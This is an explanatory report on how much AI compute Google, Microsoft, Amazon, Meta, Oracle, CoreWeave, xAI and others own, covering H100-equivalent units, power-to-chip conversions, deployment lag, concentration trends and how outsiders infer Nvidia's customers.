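# How much AI compute the large technology companies, AI developers and GPU clouds hold

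## What does it mean to say that a firm holds AI compute?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, to do the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers need it both to train models and to run the finished models for users (inference). A few companies own most of these chips, which work by the thousand in large data centers. Few of these companies publish a count, so the public figures are mostly estimates. A large share of the figures comes from the research group Epoch AI, which assembles them from chipmakers' accounts, analysts' reports and company statements.

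The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs the Trainium series. All three companies outsource manufacturing, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of their chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and one chip at full load needs roughly 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

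Three kinds of firm matter here. A hyperscaler is one of the five US companies with the largest data-center fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. (Some writers leave out Oracle.) Microsoft runs its own products on some of its chips and rents others out. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, trains the most capable models. These categories overlap. Google DeepMind, for example, is a frontier developer inside a hyperscaler. Frontier developers differ in how many of their chips they own. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI own almost none of the chips they use, whereas xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer and now part of SpaceX, mostly uses its own.

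### Ordered, owned, operational, rented, announced

News reports use "has" for at least five different quantities, and the gaps between them can run to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Orders come earliest. In August 2024 the news site The Information reported that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, for about $15 billion. By January 2025 it had reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered $10 billion or more of Blackwell racks. Epoch AI notes that buyers cancelled or delayed at least some of those orders after the racks overheated. An order is fairly good evidence that a firm intends to buy chips, but the firm can't train a model on chips it has only ordered.

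Owned compute means the chips that a firm has bought and received, regardless of who uses them. Operational compute includes only those that are installed, powered and available for work. By Epoch AI's median estimates, CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, of which about 497,000 were in service and the rest were waiting for data-center power.

A firm may use compute that another firm owns. Meta owns a huge amount of compute and has also signed deals to rent more from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents from neoclouds and provides some of that capacity to its own customers. Companies speak of "buying" compute when they mean paying to use another firm's machines, so a headline about a developer buying capacity usually describes a lease.

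Companies increasingly announce future capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, without giving a chip count. In March 2026 Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI interprets this as a delivery target, equal to roughly 600,000 chips. By its reading, at most a modest part of these had arrived when Tan spoke.

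### One batch of chips, from order to tenant

A single purchase can involve all of these categories. For example, Oracle reportedly buys all the GPUs for the data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, and as far as Epoch AI can tell, OpenAI has no stake in it.

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. Those chips did not yet count toward any company's total. At under $50,000 per GPU with networking, they should cost about $20 billion, so the $40 billion may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Finished chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered are part of its inventory, which was worth $21 billion across all products at the end of 2025. Epoch AI excludes that inventory from its ownership totals.

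Nvidia books the sale on delivery, often to a server maker such as Foxconn or Dell, which builds the chips into racks. In its regulatory filings, Nvidia then treats the server maker as the direct customer and Oracle as an indirect one. Nvidia can only estimate how much of its revenue comes from indirect customers, using purchase orders and similar records. Epoch AI works from Nvidia's sales, so it counts the batch as compute Oracle owns from about this point, even if the racks are still in a factory.

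When the racks reach Texas, Oracle counts their cost as capital expenditure (capex), its spending on lasting assets. Oracle leases its data centers, so its capex excludes the cost of the building. The chips count towards the site's operational capacity only after technicians install the racks and switch them on. Once OpenAI starts using the chips, it includes their power draw in the capacity it reports as its own.

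From then on, the same chips correctly count toward both Oracle's total, as owner, and OpenAI's, as user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, not the tenant, and Epoch publishes separate estimates for users. Adding a figure from one set to a figure from the other would count these chips twice. In the case of the reported order, the 400,000-GPU phase at Abilene was still incomplete in April 2026.

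A firm may not fully own the compute it is counted as holding. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's two large data centers in the Memphis area, but Epoch AI assigns such sites to the technology company and warns readers not to use its figures to value anyone's assets. Epoch AI also counts xAI's chips differently from those of the hyperscalers. Its xAI estimate starts from the capacity running at the data centers, so it mostly leaves out chips that haven't been installed. Its hyperscaler estimates start from sales and include uninstalled chips.

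### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be very useful, so the size of a fleet is usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e), with Nvidia's H100 as the reference chip. The number of H100e is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead.

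Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so:

1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 ≈ 2,300,000 H100e

Amazon's Trainium2 goes the other way. It peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second, and 1,299 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.66. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, hence:

1,400,000 Trainium2 × 0.66 ≈ 920,000 H100e

By plain count the Trainium2 fleet is 40% larger than the million TPUs. In H100e it is 60% smaller.

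The unit was chosen partly for convenience. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and developers now commonly use 8-bit numbers both to train and to run models. Another number format would usually give similar ratios between chips, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed on most of them. But Epoch AI also calls the unit "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper", and its imperfections are considerable.

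Memory is the clearest example of what H100e leaves out. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, but it counts as 1.00 H100e because it does the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites August 2025 surveys by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and an H200 for $1.60. The best evidence for using the unit comes from the same surveys. A GB200, which counts as about 2.5 H100e, rented for $3.30 an hour, or about $1.30 per H100e, the same as the H100. Across these three Nvidia chips, rental prices per H100e are within about a quarter of each other.

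Comparisons between designers have no such check. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that memory bandwidth may limit a chip with an impressive operations figure, and that the networking between chips matters too. It also tells customers not to expect a model trained on one kind of chip to perform well on another without adaptation. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) captures some of these limits with an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw arithmetic. On that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026). A fleet of recent chips may therefore be much more useful for inference than its H100e total suggests.

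Figures for compute holdings do not account for utilisation. An idle chip counts in full, and even Epoch AI's figures for the compute that developers "use" measure the capacity available to them, whether or not it is in use.

### From megawatts to chips

Power is often the only concrete figure a company discloses, so analysts use it to estimate compute. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e as of March 2026, or about 864 H100e per megawatt. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. Multiplying another site's IT power by that ratio gives a first guess at its compute.

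It is only a first guess, because the right ratio depends on the chip. The table shows the ratio for each chip, calculated by dividing the per-chip figures that Epoch AI uses in its models.

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | about 1,450 W | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about 870 W | about 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | about 2,090 W | about 1,210 |
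| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | about 1,700 W | about 1,350 |

A gigawatt could thus mean 690,000 H100e or nearly twice that. Abilene runs on Blackwell chips, but at the GB200's ratio its 590 MW would support about 710,000 H100e, 40% more than the estimate. The gap could arise because power capacity was ready before all the chips were installed, or because overheads are higher than the specifications imply.

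When a company gives its compute in megawatts, it may also mean chip power, IT power or facility power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Including its share of the server brings that to 1,275 watts, and adding networking and other IT equipment brings it to about 1,450. Facility power, which also includes cooling and losses, is 1.1 to 1.7 times the IT power by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 1,600 to 2,500 watts per chip. So "100 megawatts of H100s" is about 143,000 chips if the company means chip power, 69,000 if it means IT power, and between 40,000 and 63,000 if it means facility power.

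Companies do not always say whether the power figures they report are for IT equipment alone or for the whole facility. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 without saying which it meant. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that this was IT power, partly because a facility figure would imply a surprisingly small fleet, and 10% odds that it was facility power, in which case the IT figure would be between about 1.1 and 1.7 gigawatts. These odds are a judgement about how the industry uses such figures.

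### The deployment lag

Between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data center, someone has to build it into a server, ship it, install it and connect it to power. Epoch AI models this deployment lag as half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one, but says that detailed evidence is lacking. Its main reference point is CoreWeave, which described an installation time of about three months and had cut that to weeks by late 2025. Overheating GB200 racks held up many deployments for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received the servers.

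A three-month delay between sale and installation matters because the stock of AI compute is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the worldwide stock, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 32% a quarter. If every chip takes one quarter to install, only the chips sold at least three months ago are running today, and they make up 76% of the total. With a lag of half a quarter the share is 87%, and with two quarters it is 58%. If the stock grew by 10% a year, a one-quarter lag would leave only about 2% of it idle.

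The group's estimates for individual firms fall in the same range. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the chips Google owned were operational at the end of 2025, and about 74% of Meta's. The 90% interval for Google (the 5th to the 95th percentile of simulated outcomes) runs from 55% to 88%, which implies that between 12% and 45% of the compute Google owned was not yet running. The problem has not gone away since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

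Assuming the same lag for every chip is a simplification, and it can understate the share in use. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into service immediately. If the stock triples annually, 56% of it is running, compared with 33% if every chip is delayed by a year. Very long delays across the whole industry are unlikely to last, because buyers cannot keep buying chips they have nowhere to install, and chipmakers' sales would eventually fall.

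## Which firms hold the most AI compute, and how have their shares changed since 2020?

Google holds the most AI compute, with about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million. Microsoft was second, Amazon and Meta followed with similar amounts, and Oracle was a distant fifth. Together, these five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024. These estimates come mostly from Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset.

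| Owner | Owned compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | – | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | – | 13% |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | – | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 554,000 | 554,000–714,000 | 3% |
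| Chinese firms together | about 1 million | – | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.2 million | – | 16% |

The figures for Google, Meta and xAI are inputs to Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the chips, and CoreWeave's come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded values from the dataset, reported without intervals in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). That article wrongly names AMD instead of Nvidia as Amazon's main outside supplier, but its totals are sound. Together with Epoch AI's own figures for Google and Meta, they add up to 14.3 million H100e for the five firms, or 71% of 20 million, which is the share Epoch AI publishes. The last row is 20 million minus the other rows.

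Epoch AI calculated shares only through the end of 2025 because the data for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final. The lower ranks have probably changed since then. By mid-2026, xAI's two Memphis data centers held around 1.4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, which is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

### What the dataset counts

The dataset is a running total of the chips each owner has acquired since the start of 2022. It covers Nvidia's and AMD's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI believes that these make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The dataset omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do, so its totals for Meta and Microsoft are slightly too low.

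Epoch AI credits every TPU made by the end of 2025 to Google, and every Trainium chip to Amazon. It divides Nvidia's sales among buyers using Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Google's total therefore depends mostly on how many TPUs were made, while Microsoft's depends mostly on how Epoch divides Nvidia's sales.

The dataset does not show where the chips are, so the 71% held by five American companies is not the same as the share located in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, and Chinese firms can rent capacity outside China.

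### "Other" and China

The 3.2 million H100e in the last row belong to many firms, which together would rank third. Epoch AI has no full breakdown by owner. Neoclouds smaller than CoreWeave, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, probably own the largest part, and there are at least dozens of them.

Nvidia calls projects "sovereign AI" when governments outside the United States support them to build up domestic capacity. These made up about 15% of its data-center revenue in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations. But companies own most of these projects, so the category overlaps heavily with the neoclouds. The rest of "Other" includes research bodies, such as the US national laboratories, and businesses that run their own chips, such as Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100e for training.

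Because "Other" is a remainder, any error in the named firms' estimates also changes it. If Epoch AI credits Microsoft with too few chips, the missing ones appear to belong to unnamed small owners, and ownership looks less concentrated than it is.

Some of the chips in "Other" have probably gone to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese firms' share of the world total at just over 5%, and falling. That figure covers only official purchases: Huawei's chips, the versions that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls, and Nvidia chips bought before the controls began. At the end of April 2026 Epoch AI added a separate category for smuggled Nvidia chips, and it estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. By comparison, Chinese firms have officially bought about 400,000 H100e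 of Nvidia chips since 2022. Most smugglers seem to go through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so the world total already includes the smuggled chips under other buyers.

Moving them to the Chinese row would raise it from about 5% to between 7% and 13%. At 13%, Chinese firms together would hold about as much as Amazon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiles data on individual AI supercomputers, gives China a higher share, at 15% of the performance in its dataset, compared with about 75% for the United States. Those shares cover only the machines in the dataset, grouped by country, and date from before most of the chips in the table were sold.

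### How firm is the ranking?

Even when two firms' intervals overlap, it is often clear which firm is ahead. Epoch AI explains that its intervals for Nvidia chips combine uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia has sold with uncertainty about what share each buyer took. An error in the number sold moves every buyer's figure in the same direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia had sold between 10 and 16 million H100e, and that Meta bought 13% of them and Amazon 9%. Meta would then own between 1.3 and 2.1 million and Amazon between 0.9 and 1.4 million. Meta would be ahead whatever the total, even though the ranges overlap, because Amazon reaches 1.4 million only if Nvidia sold 16 million, and in that case Meta has 2.1 million. Only an error in the percentages could change the order.

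The argument applies to chips from the same supplier, so it is weaker for comparing Google with Microsoft. About three quarters of Google's compute is TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while Microsoft relies mostly on Nvidia. If Microsoft's total were as uncertain as Epoch AI's figure for Meta's Nvidia chips (1.84 million, with an interval of 1.42 to 2.37 million), its interval would run from about 2.7 to 4.5 million, and the top would be above the bottom of Google's. Google's first place still looks fairly safe, because Microsoft would lead only if both estimates were wrong by a lot and in opposite directions. An undercount of Nvidia's sales would also raise Google's total, since Google owns about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips.

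Amazon ranks third, but its position is uncertain. Its lead over Meta is about 200,000 H100e, much less than the uncertainty in Meta's figure alone. Errors in the Nvidia total would affect both firms, but they wouldn't fully cancel out in the comparison, because about half of Amazon's compute is its own chips and a fifth of Meta's comes from AMD.

On 23 March 2026, two weeks before the ownership dataset came out, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million because of new disclosures from Amazon, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip-sales data. At 0.66 H100e per chip, the difference is about 700,000 H100e. On the old count, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million H100e, clearly more than Meta and not much less than Microsoft. In January, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%. Without that increase, Google would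 have about 4 million H100e and would still rank first.

Epoch AI's totals for CoreWeave and xAI aren't directly comparable, because it counts all purchased chips for CoreWeave but mostly running chips for xAI. CoreWeave was still ahead of xAI at the end of 2025 when counting only its running chips, which came to about 781,000 H100e.

### A count of named clusters

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) adds up the Nvidia GPUs in individual clusters instead of using sales estimates. It draws on company filings, operators' own material and trade reporting. It lists each cluster under its owner or operator, so tenants do not add to the total, and separates deployed chips from those being installed and those only announced.

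As of 1 July 2026 the index had 460,904 deployed GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and about 120,000 of the newer Blackwell generation. At roughly 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, that makes:

460,904 + 120,000 × 2.5 ≈ 760,000 H100e

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The index's world total is about 6% of that, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave's fleet alone.

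Its ranking is also very different, with xAI first among Hopper owners because the 200,000 GPUs of its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, make up 43% of all those tracked. Tesla is next with about 66,000, followed by Meta's clusters with 49,152 and a CoreWeave cluster with 42,000. But CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, and nearly all the chips it had added in the previous two years were Hoppers. A firm's place in the index depends mainly on how much information is public about its individual sites. Air Street Press says it does not invent counts for cloud companies that disclose none.

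The index is still useful as a lower bound and for showing how far announcements exceed deployments. Of the GB200 and GB300 chips it tracks, the main Blackwell versions for large clusters, 100,128 were deployed, 308,640 were being installed and 1.66 million had only been announced. The index misses most of the five hyperscalers' fleets, so it gives no reason to doubt their ranking.

### Why published figures for the top five differ

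Epoch AI now estimates that the five hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Other published figures are lower. When the dataset was new, Epoch AI wrote on its newsletter site that the five controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from about 60%. Network World reported "more than 60%" on 10 April 2026.

The difference is a revision. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, on 15 April the group corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The changelog doesn't mention the top five's share, but the arithmetic fits:

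Before: 14.3 million ÷ 21 million ≈ 68%

After: 14.3 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 71%

A 5% correction also raises the early 2024 figure from 60% to 63%. The launch post is dated 6 April but gives "over 70%", so Epoch AI presumably updated it after the correction. The revision raised both the starting and ending figures but barely changed the trend, a rise of seven or eight percentage points in under two years.

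### What can be known about 2020 to 2023

Epoch AI starts its series of shares in 2024 because it tracks TPUs only from 2023, and a total built on less than a year of past data would be unstable.

The dataset begins at the start of 2022 but does not include Google's TPUs until 2023, although Google had been running them for years. Nvidia's chips are the only ones counted at first, so Nvidia appears to have 100% of the world's AI compute. Its share drops and Google's jumps when TPUs are added, but this need not reflect a sudden change in any data center.

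The evidence on who bought Nvidia's chips is thin for these years as well. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024, and Epoch AI extends them back to 2023 with more uncertainty. Firmer evidence comes from Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2024 (roughly calendar 2023), which estimated that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of total revenue. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* names Microsoft as the main candidate, and analysts also gave Microsoft 19% for the period through 2024.

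An earlier estimate by Epoch AI covers early 2022 to mid-2024. Epoch took Nvidia's data-center revenue of $111 billion over those ten quarters, subtracted networking revenue and divided the rest by likely chip prices, which gave about 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It then divided the chips among four large buyers according to their estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue, and added Google's TPUs using analysts' reports. Voronoi, a data graphics site, published a version of the estimate in which Google had 1.24 million H100e, Microsoft 660,000, Meta 400,000 and Amazon 290,000.

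Voronoi's breakdown of Google's total is doubtful. It attributes 320,000 H100 equivalents to TPUs, but The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported that Epoch AI found Google's TPUs equalled at least 600,000 H100s. Voronoi may have swapped the figures for Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips.

Joining this count to the current dataset would be misleading. Google holds about a third of all the compute counted in mid-2024 in the older count, but only about a fifth of the world total, or 1.36 million H100e, at the end of 2024 in the newer one. Google is very unlikely to have lost that much share in six months, and part of the gap probably comes from the unit. The older count compared chips by their 16-bit speed, so chips without a faster 8-bit mode counted for twice as much as they do in today's H100e.

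For 2022 itself, a rough calculation from the same revenue data shows how small the stock was. Nvidia's data-center revenue for the year was about $15 billion. If about three quarters of that paid for A100s, the leading chip before the H100, at around $12,000 each, Nvidia sold roughly 950,000 of them. An A100 performs about 0.32 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100:

950,000 A100s × 0.32 ≈ 300,000 H100e

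That is about 1.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, old holdings soon make up little of the total, so uncertainty about 2022 barely affects today's ranking. But because of that uncertainty, nobody can reconstruct the 2022 shares with any confidence.

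Capital expenditure is a poor guide to how many AI chips a firm had in 2020 to 2022. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia purchases reached about 30% of capex at Microsoft and Meta only in 2024, after growing rapidly through 2023, so most of the earlier spending must have gone on other things. Oracle, for example, doubled its capex in 2022, but as part of a general move into cloud computing.

Counts of named clusters are no better. Air Street Press tracks a total of 41,208 A100s, about 4% of the number Nvidia probably sold in 2022 alone.

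One data series spans the whole period, but it covers data centers of every kind. According to Network World, the market research firm Synergy Research Group found that companies' own on-premises facilities held 56% of worldwide data-center capacity in 2018 and hold 32% now. Hyperscale operators (a broader group than the five firms here) hold 48%. Computing in general therefore shifted toward large operators over these years, and AI chips may have too.

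Chinese firms' share has probably fallen. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the first export controls in 2022, well above their share of official purchases today. It is unclear whether Google's share has risen or fallen. Google was already running its own chips on a large scale in 2020, when the other hyperscalers had bought far fewer GPUs than they own now, so its share could have been higher then than today's 25%.

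### Concentration at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025

Two dates are close enough together and well enough documented for a proper comparison. Useful measures are the largest owner's share, the combined share of the five largest, and the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all owners' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 if one owner holds everything (100²) and 1,000 if ten owners hold equal shares (10 × 10²). Squaring gives large owners disproportionate weight.

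At the end of 2024, Google held 1.36 million H100e, Meta 829,000 and xAI's data center 167,000, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs were nearly all Hoppers, so they come to about 250,000 H100e. The world total tripled during 2025, so it was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle take one more step. Meta had 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 and accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Microsoft's share was about 21%:

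603,000 × 21 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.15 million H100e

The same method gives 440,000 for Amazon, which accounts for 8% of the revenue, and 270,000 for Oracle, which accounts for about 5%. The method seems sound, because it gives 439,000 for Google's Nvidia chips, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 433,000. Scaling AMD chips in the same way from Meta's holdings adds about 130,000 for Microsoft and 40,000 for Oracle.

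| Owner | Share, end of 2024 | Squared | Share, end of 2025 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20.3% | 412 | 24.9% | 620 |
| Microsoft | 19.1% | 365 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Meta | 12.4% | 154 | 11.6% | 134 |
| Amazon | 6.6% | 44 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Oracle | 4.8% | 23 | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 3.7% | 14 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 2.5% | 6 | 2.8% | 8 |
| **Top five / index** | **63%** | **about 1,020** | **71%** | **about 1,270** |

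In 2025, the largest owner's share rose from 20% to 25%, the top five's share from 63% to 71%, and the concentration index from about 1,020 to 1,270. An index of 1,020 corresponds to about ten owners of equal size, and 1,270 to about eight.

The index leaves out the small owners in "Other" and the individual Chinese firms, whose holdings are unknown. Including them would not change the index much. Even if firms as large as CoreWeave held all the remaining compute, it would be at most 1,130 for 2024 and 1,360 for 2025.

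Errors in the large holdings affect the index more. If Google's true total was at the top of its interval in 2024 and at the bottom in 2025, the index would have risen only from about 1,130 to 1,180. That combination is unlikely, because a mistake in how Epoch AI counts TPUs would probably shift both years' totals in the same direction. The 2024 column also omits any Amazon-designed chips that Amazon had by then. If those amounted to 200,000 H100e, for instance, the 2024 index would be about 50 points higher.

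Google and Amazon, the two firms with large chip programmes of their own, account for all of the net rise in the index. Microsoft and Meta lost share, although both bought far more chips than the year before. At the end of 2024, TPUs made up about 14% of the world's AI compute. A year later, TPUs and Trainium2 chips together made up about 23%, all of it held by top-five firms.

TPUs and Trainium2 explain only about half of the rise in the top five companies' combined share. Their share of all other compute also rose, from about 57% to 63%, because they took a larger part of Nvidia's output in 2025.

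### Is ownership still becoming more concentrated?

Nvidia's results for the quarter to January 2026 suggest that this second trend may have reversed. Its data-center revenue grew 22% from the previous quarter, and Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth. Hyperscalers accounted for "slightly over 50%" of the revenue.

The share of Nvidia's sales going to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta fell from about 60% to perhaps 53%, the value Epoch AI uses in its model. Nvidia's own figures don't show this fall because they cover different groups of firms. Through much of 2025, Nvidia gave figures of about 50% for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean these firms without Meta. The newer figure is also about 50%, but it includes Meta, which buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's output. The top five's 71% share of AI compute at the end of 2025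 already takes the fall into account, so their share may have peaked a little earlier.

Would a share of 53% be low enough to make ownership less concentrated? The five firms hold 71% of the stock, so they need 71% of new compute to stay where they are. They get all of the TPUs and Trainium chips, as long as Google and Amazon keep them. If they get 53% of everything else, the break-even point is:

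own-chip share + 53% × (1 − own-chip share) = 71%

own-chip share ≈ 38%

In 2025 TPUs and Trainium2 chips made up only about 28% of new compute. With that mix, the five companies would receive about 66% of the compute the industry adds. If total compute kept growing at 2025's rate, their share of it would fall by about one percentage point in the first quarter and by less in each later quarter, levelling off towards 66%. They would lose at most five of the eight points they had gained since early 2024.

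A single quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, since the timing of large orders can easily shift by a few weeks. But there are other reasons to expect ownership to become somewhat less concentrated. Nvidia supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to avoid depending on a few powerful buyers. Google can also no longer be assumed to own every TPU, because Anthropic began buying them directly in 2026. The roughly 600,000 chips planned for that year would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic could get 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production if analysts' forecasts are right.

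Concentration probably rose through most of 2025 and may since have levelled off or begun to fall. Even a clear fall in the top five's share of ownership would not necessarily mean that they use a smaller share of AI compute, because they also lease chips from neoclouds. Microsoft was almost certainly CoreWeave's largest customer in 2025, and Meta has signed contracts with both CoreWeave and Nebius.

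## How do outsiders work out who buys Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its customers, so outsiders have to infer one. They take the share of revenue that Nvidia attributes to the largest cloud and internet companies as a group, divide it among those companies using analysts' estimates, and check the results against each company's capital spending. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%. Microsoft's first place is well supported, but the other shares could easily be wrong by a few percentage points.

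### Customers without names

US accounting rules require Nvidia to report any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but Nvidia can withhold the name. Some filings use labels such as "Customer A", and others mention only "one direct customer".

| Period | Direct customers above 10%, as shares of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 13% |
| Year to January 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% |
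| Year to January 2026 | 22%, 14% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 23%, 16% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 21%, 17%, 16% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% |

The annual figures come from *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's annual report, and the April 2026 figures come from Nvidia's quarterly filing. Fortune (2025) reported the July 2025 shares, and EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reported the figures in the two latest rows.

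The 22% customer may not be Microsoft, even though Epoch AI credits Microsoft with a similar share, because Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server makers. A server maker may build for several clouds, each of which may also buy through other server makers.

Nvidia also reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which helps narrow down who the largest customers are. In the quarter to April 2026, the three largest direct customers spent about $17.1 billion, $13.9 billion and $13.1 billion. All Taiwanese customers together spent $12.0 billion, and those in China and the rest of the world spent less, so the three largest must have their headquarters in the United States. That rules out Foxconn and the other Taiwanese server makers, and leaves American ones, such as Dell and Supermicro, and cloud companies that buy directly. The customer that accounted for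 22% of revenue in the year to January 2026 must also be American, because it spent about $47.5 billion, more than the $42.3 billion spent by all Taiwanese customers together.

The shares also change too quickly to be a good guide to who ends up with the chips. EconoTimes points out that the July 2026 figures alone don't establish which of the half-year's three big buyers, if any, was the 16% customer. The April figures narrow it down. If the customer that spent $17.1 billion in the first quarter had also been the 16% customer in the second, it would have spent another $15.4 billion:

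($17.1 billion + $15.4 billion) ÷ $177.8 billion ≈ 18% of half-year revenue

No customer reached 18%, so Nvidia's largest direct customer in the spring must have fallen below 10%, or $9.6 billion, in the summer, a drop of more than 40%. Over the same two quarters, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose 13%. Most likely, orders moved between suppliers or shipped in uneven batches.

Figures for indirect customers would be more useful, but the only one in Nvidia's April 2026 filing is that some of them account for 10% or more of revenue. The filing also says that "one AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That amount is already counted in the cloud companies' shares of revenue.

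### The share that Nvidia volunteers

Nvidia used to state on earnings calls how much of its data-center revenue came from its largest customers. The share was usually about 50%, even as Nvidia changed the group it counted from the large cloud providers (which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) to all five hyperscalers.

If the 50% excludes Meta, the five firms' combined share rises to about 60%. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $194 billion in the year to January 2026, so the difference is about $19 billion, more than Oracle's estimated purchases that year.

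Epoch AI also assumes that these percentages include purchases through server makers. Nvidia doesn't say so, but the assumption is reasonable. So much of its hardware passes through intermediaries that the hyperscalers could hardly reach 50% through direct purchases alone.

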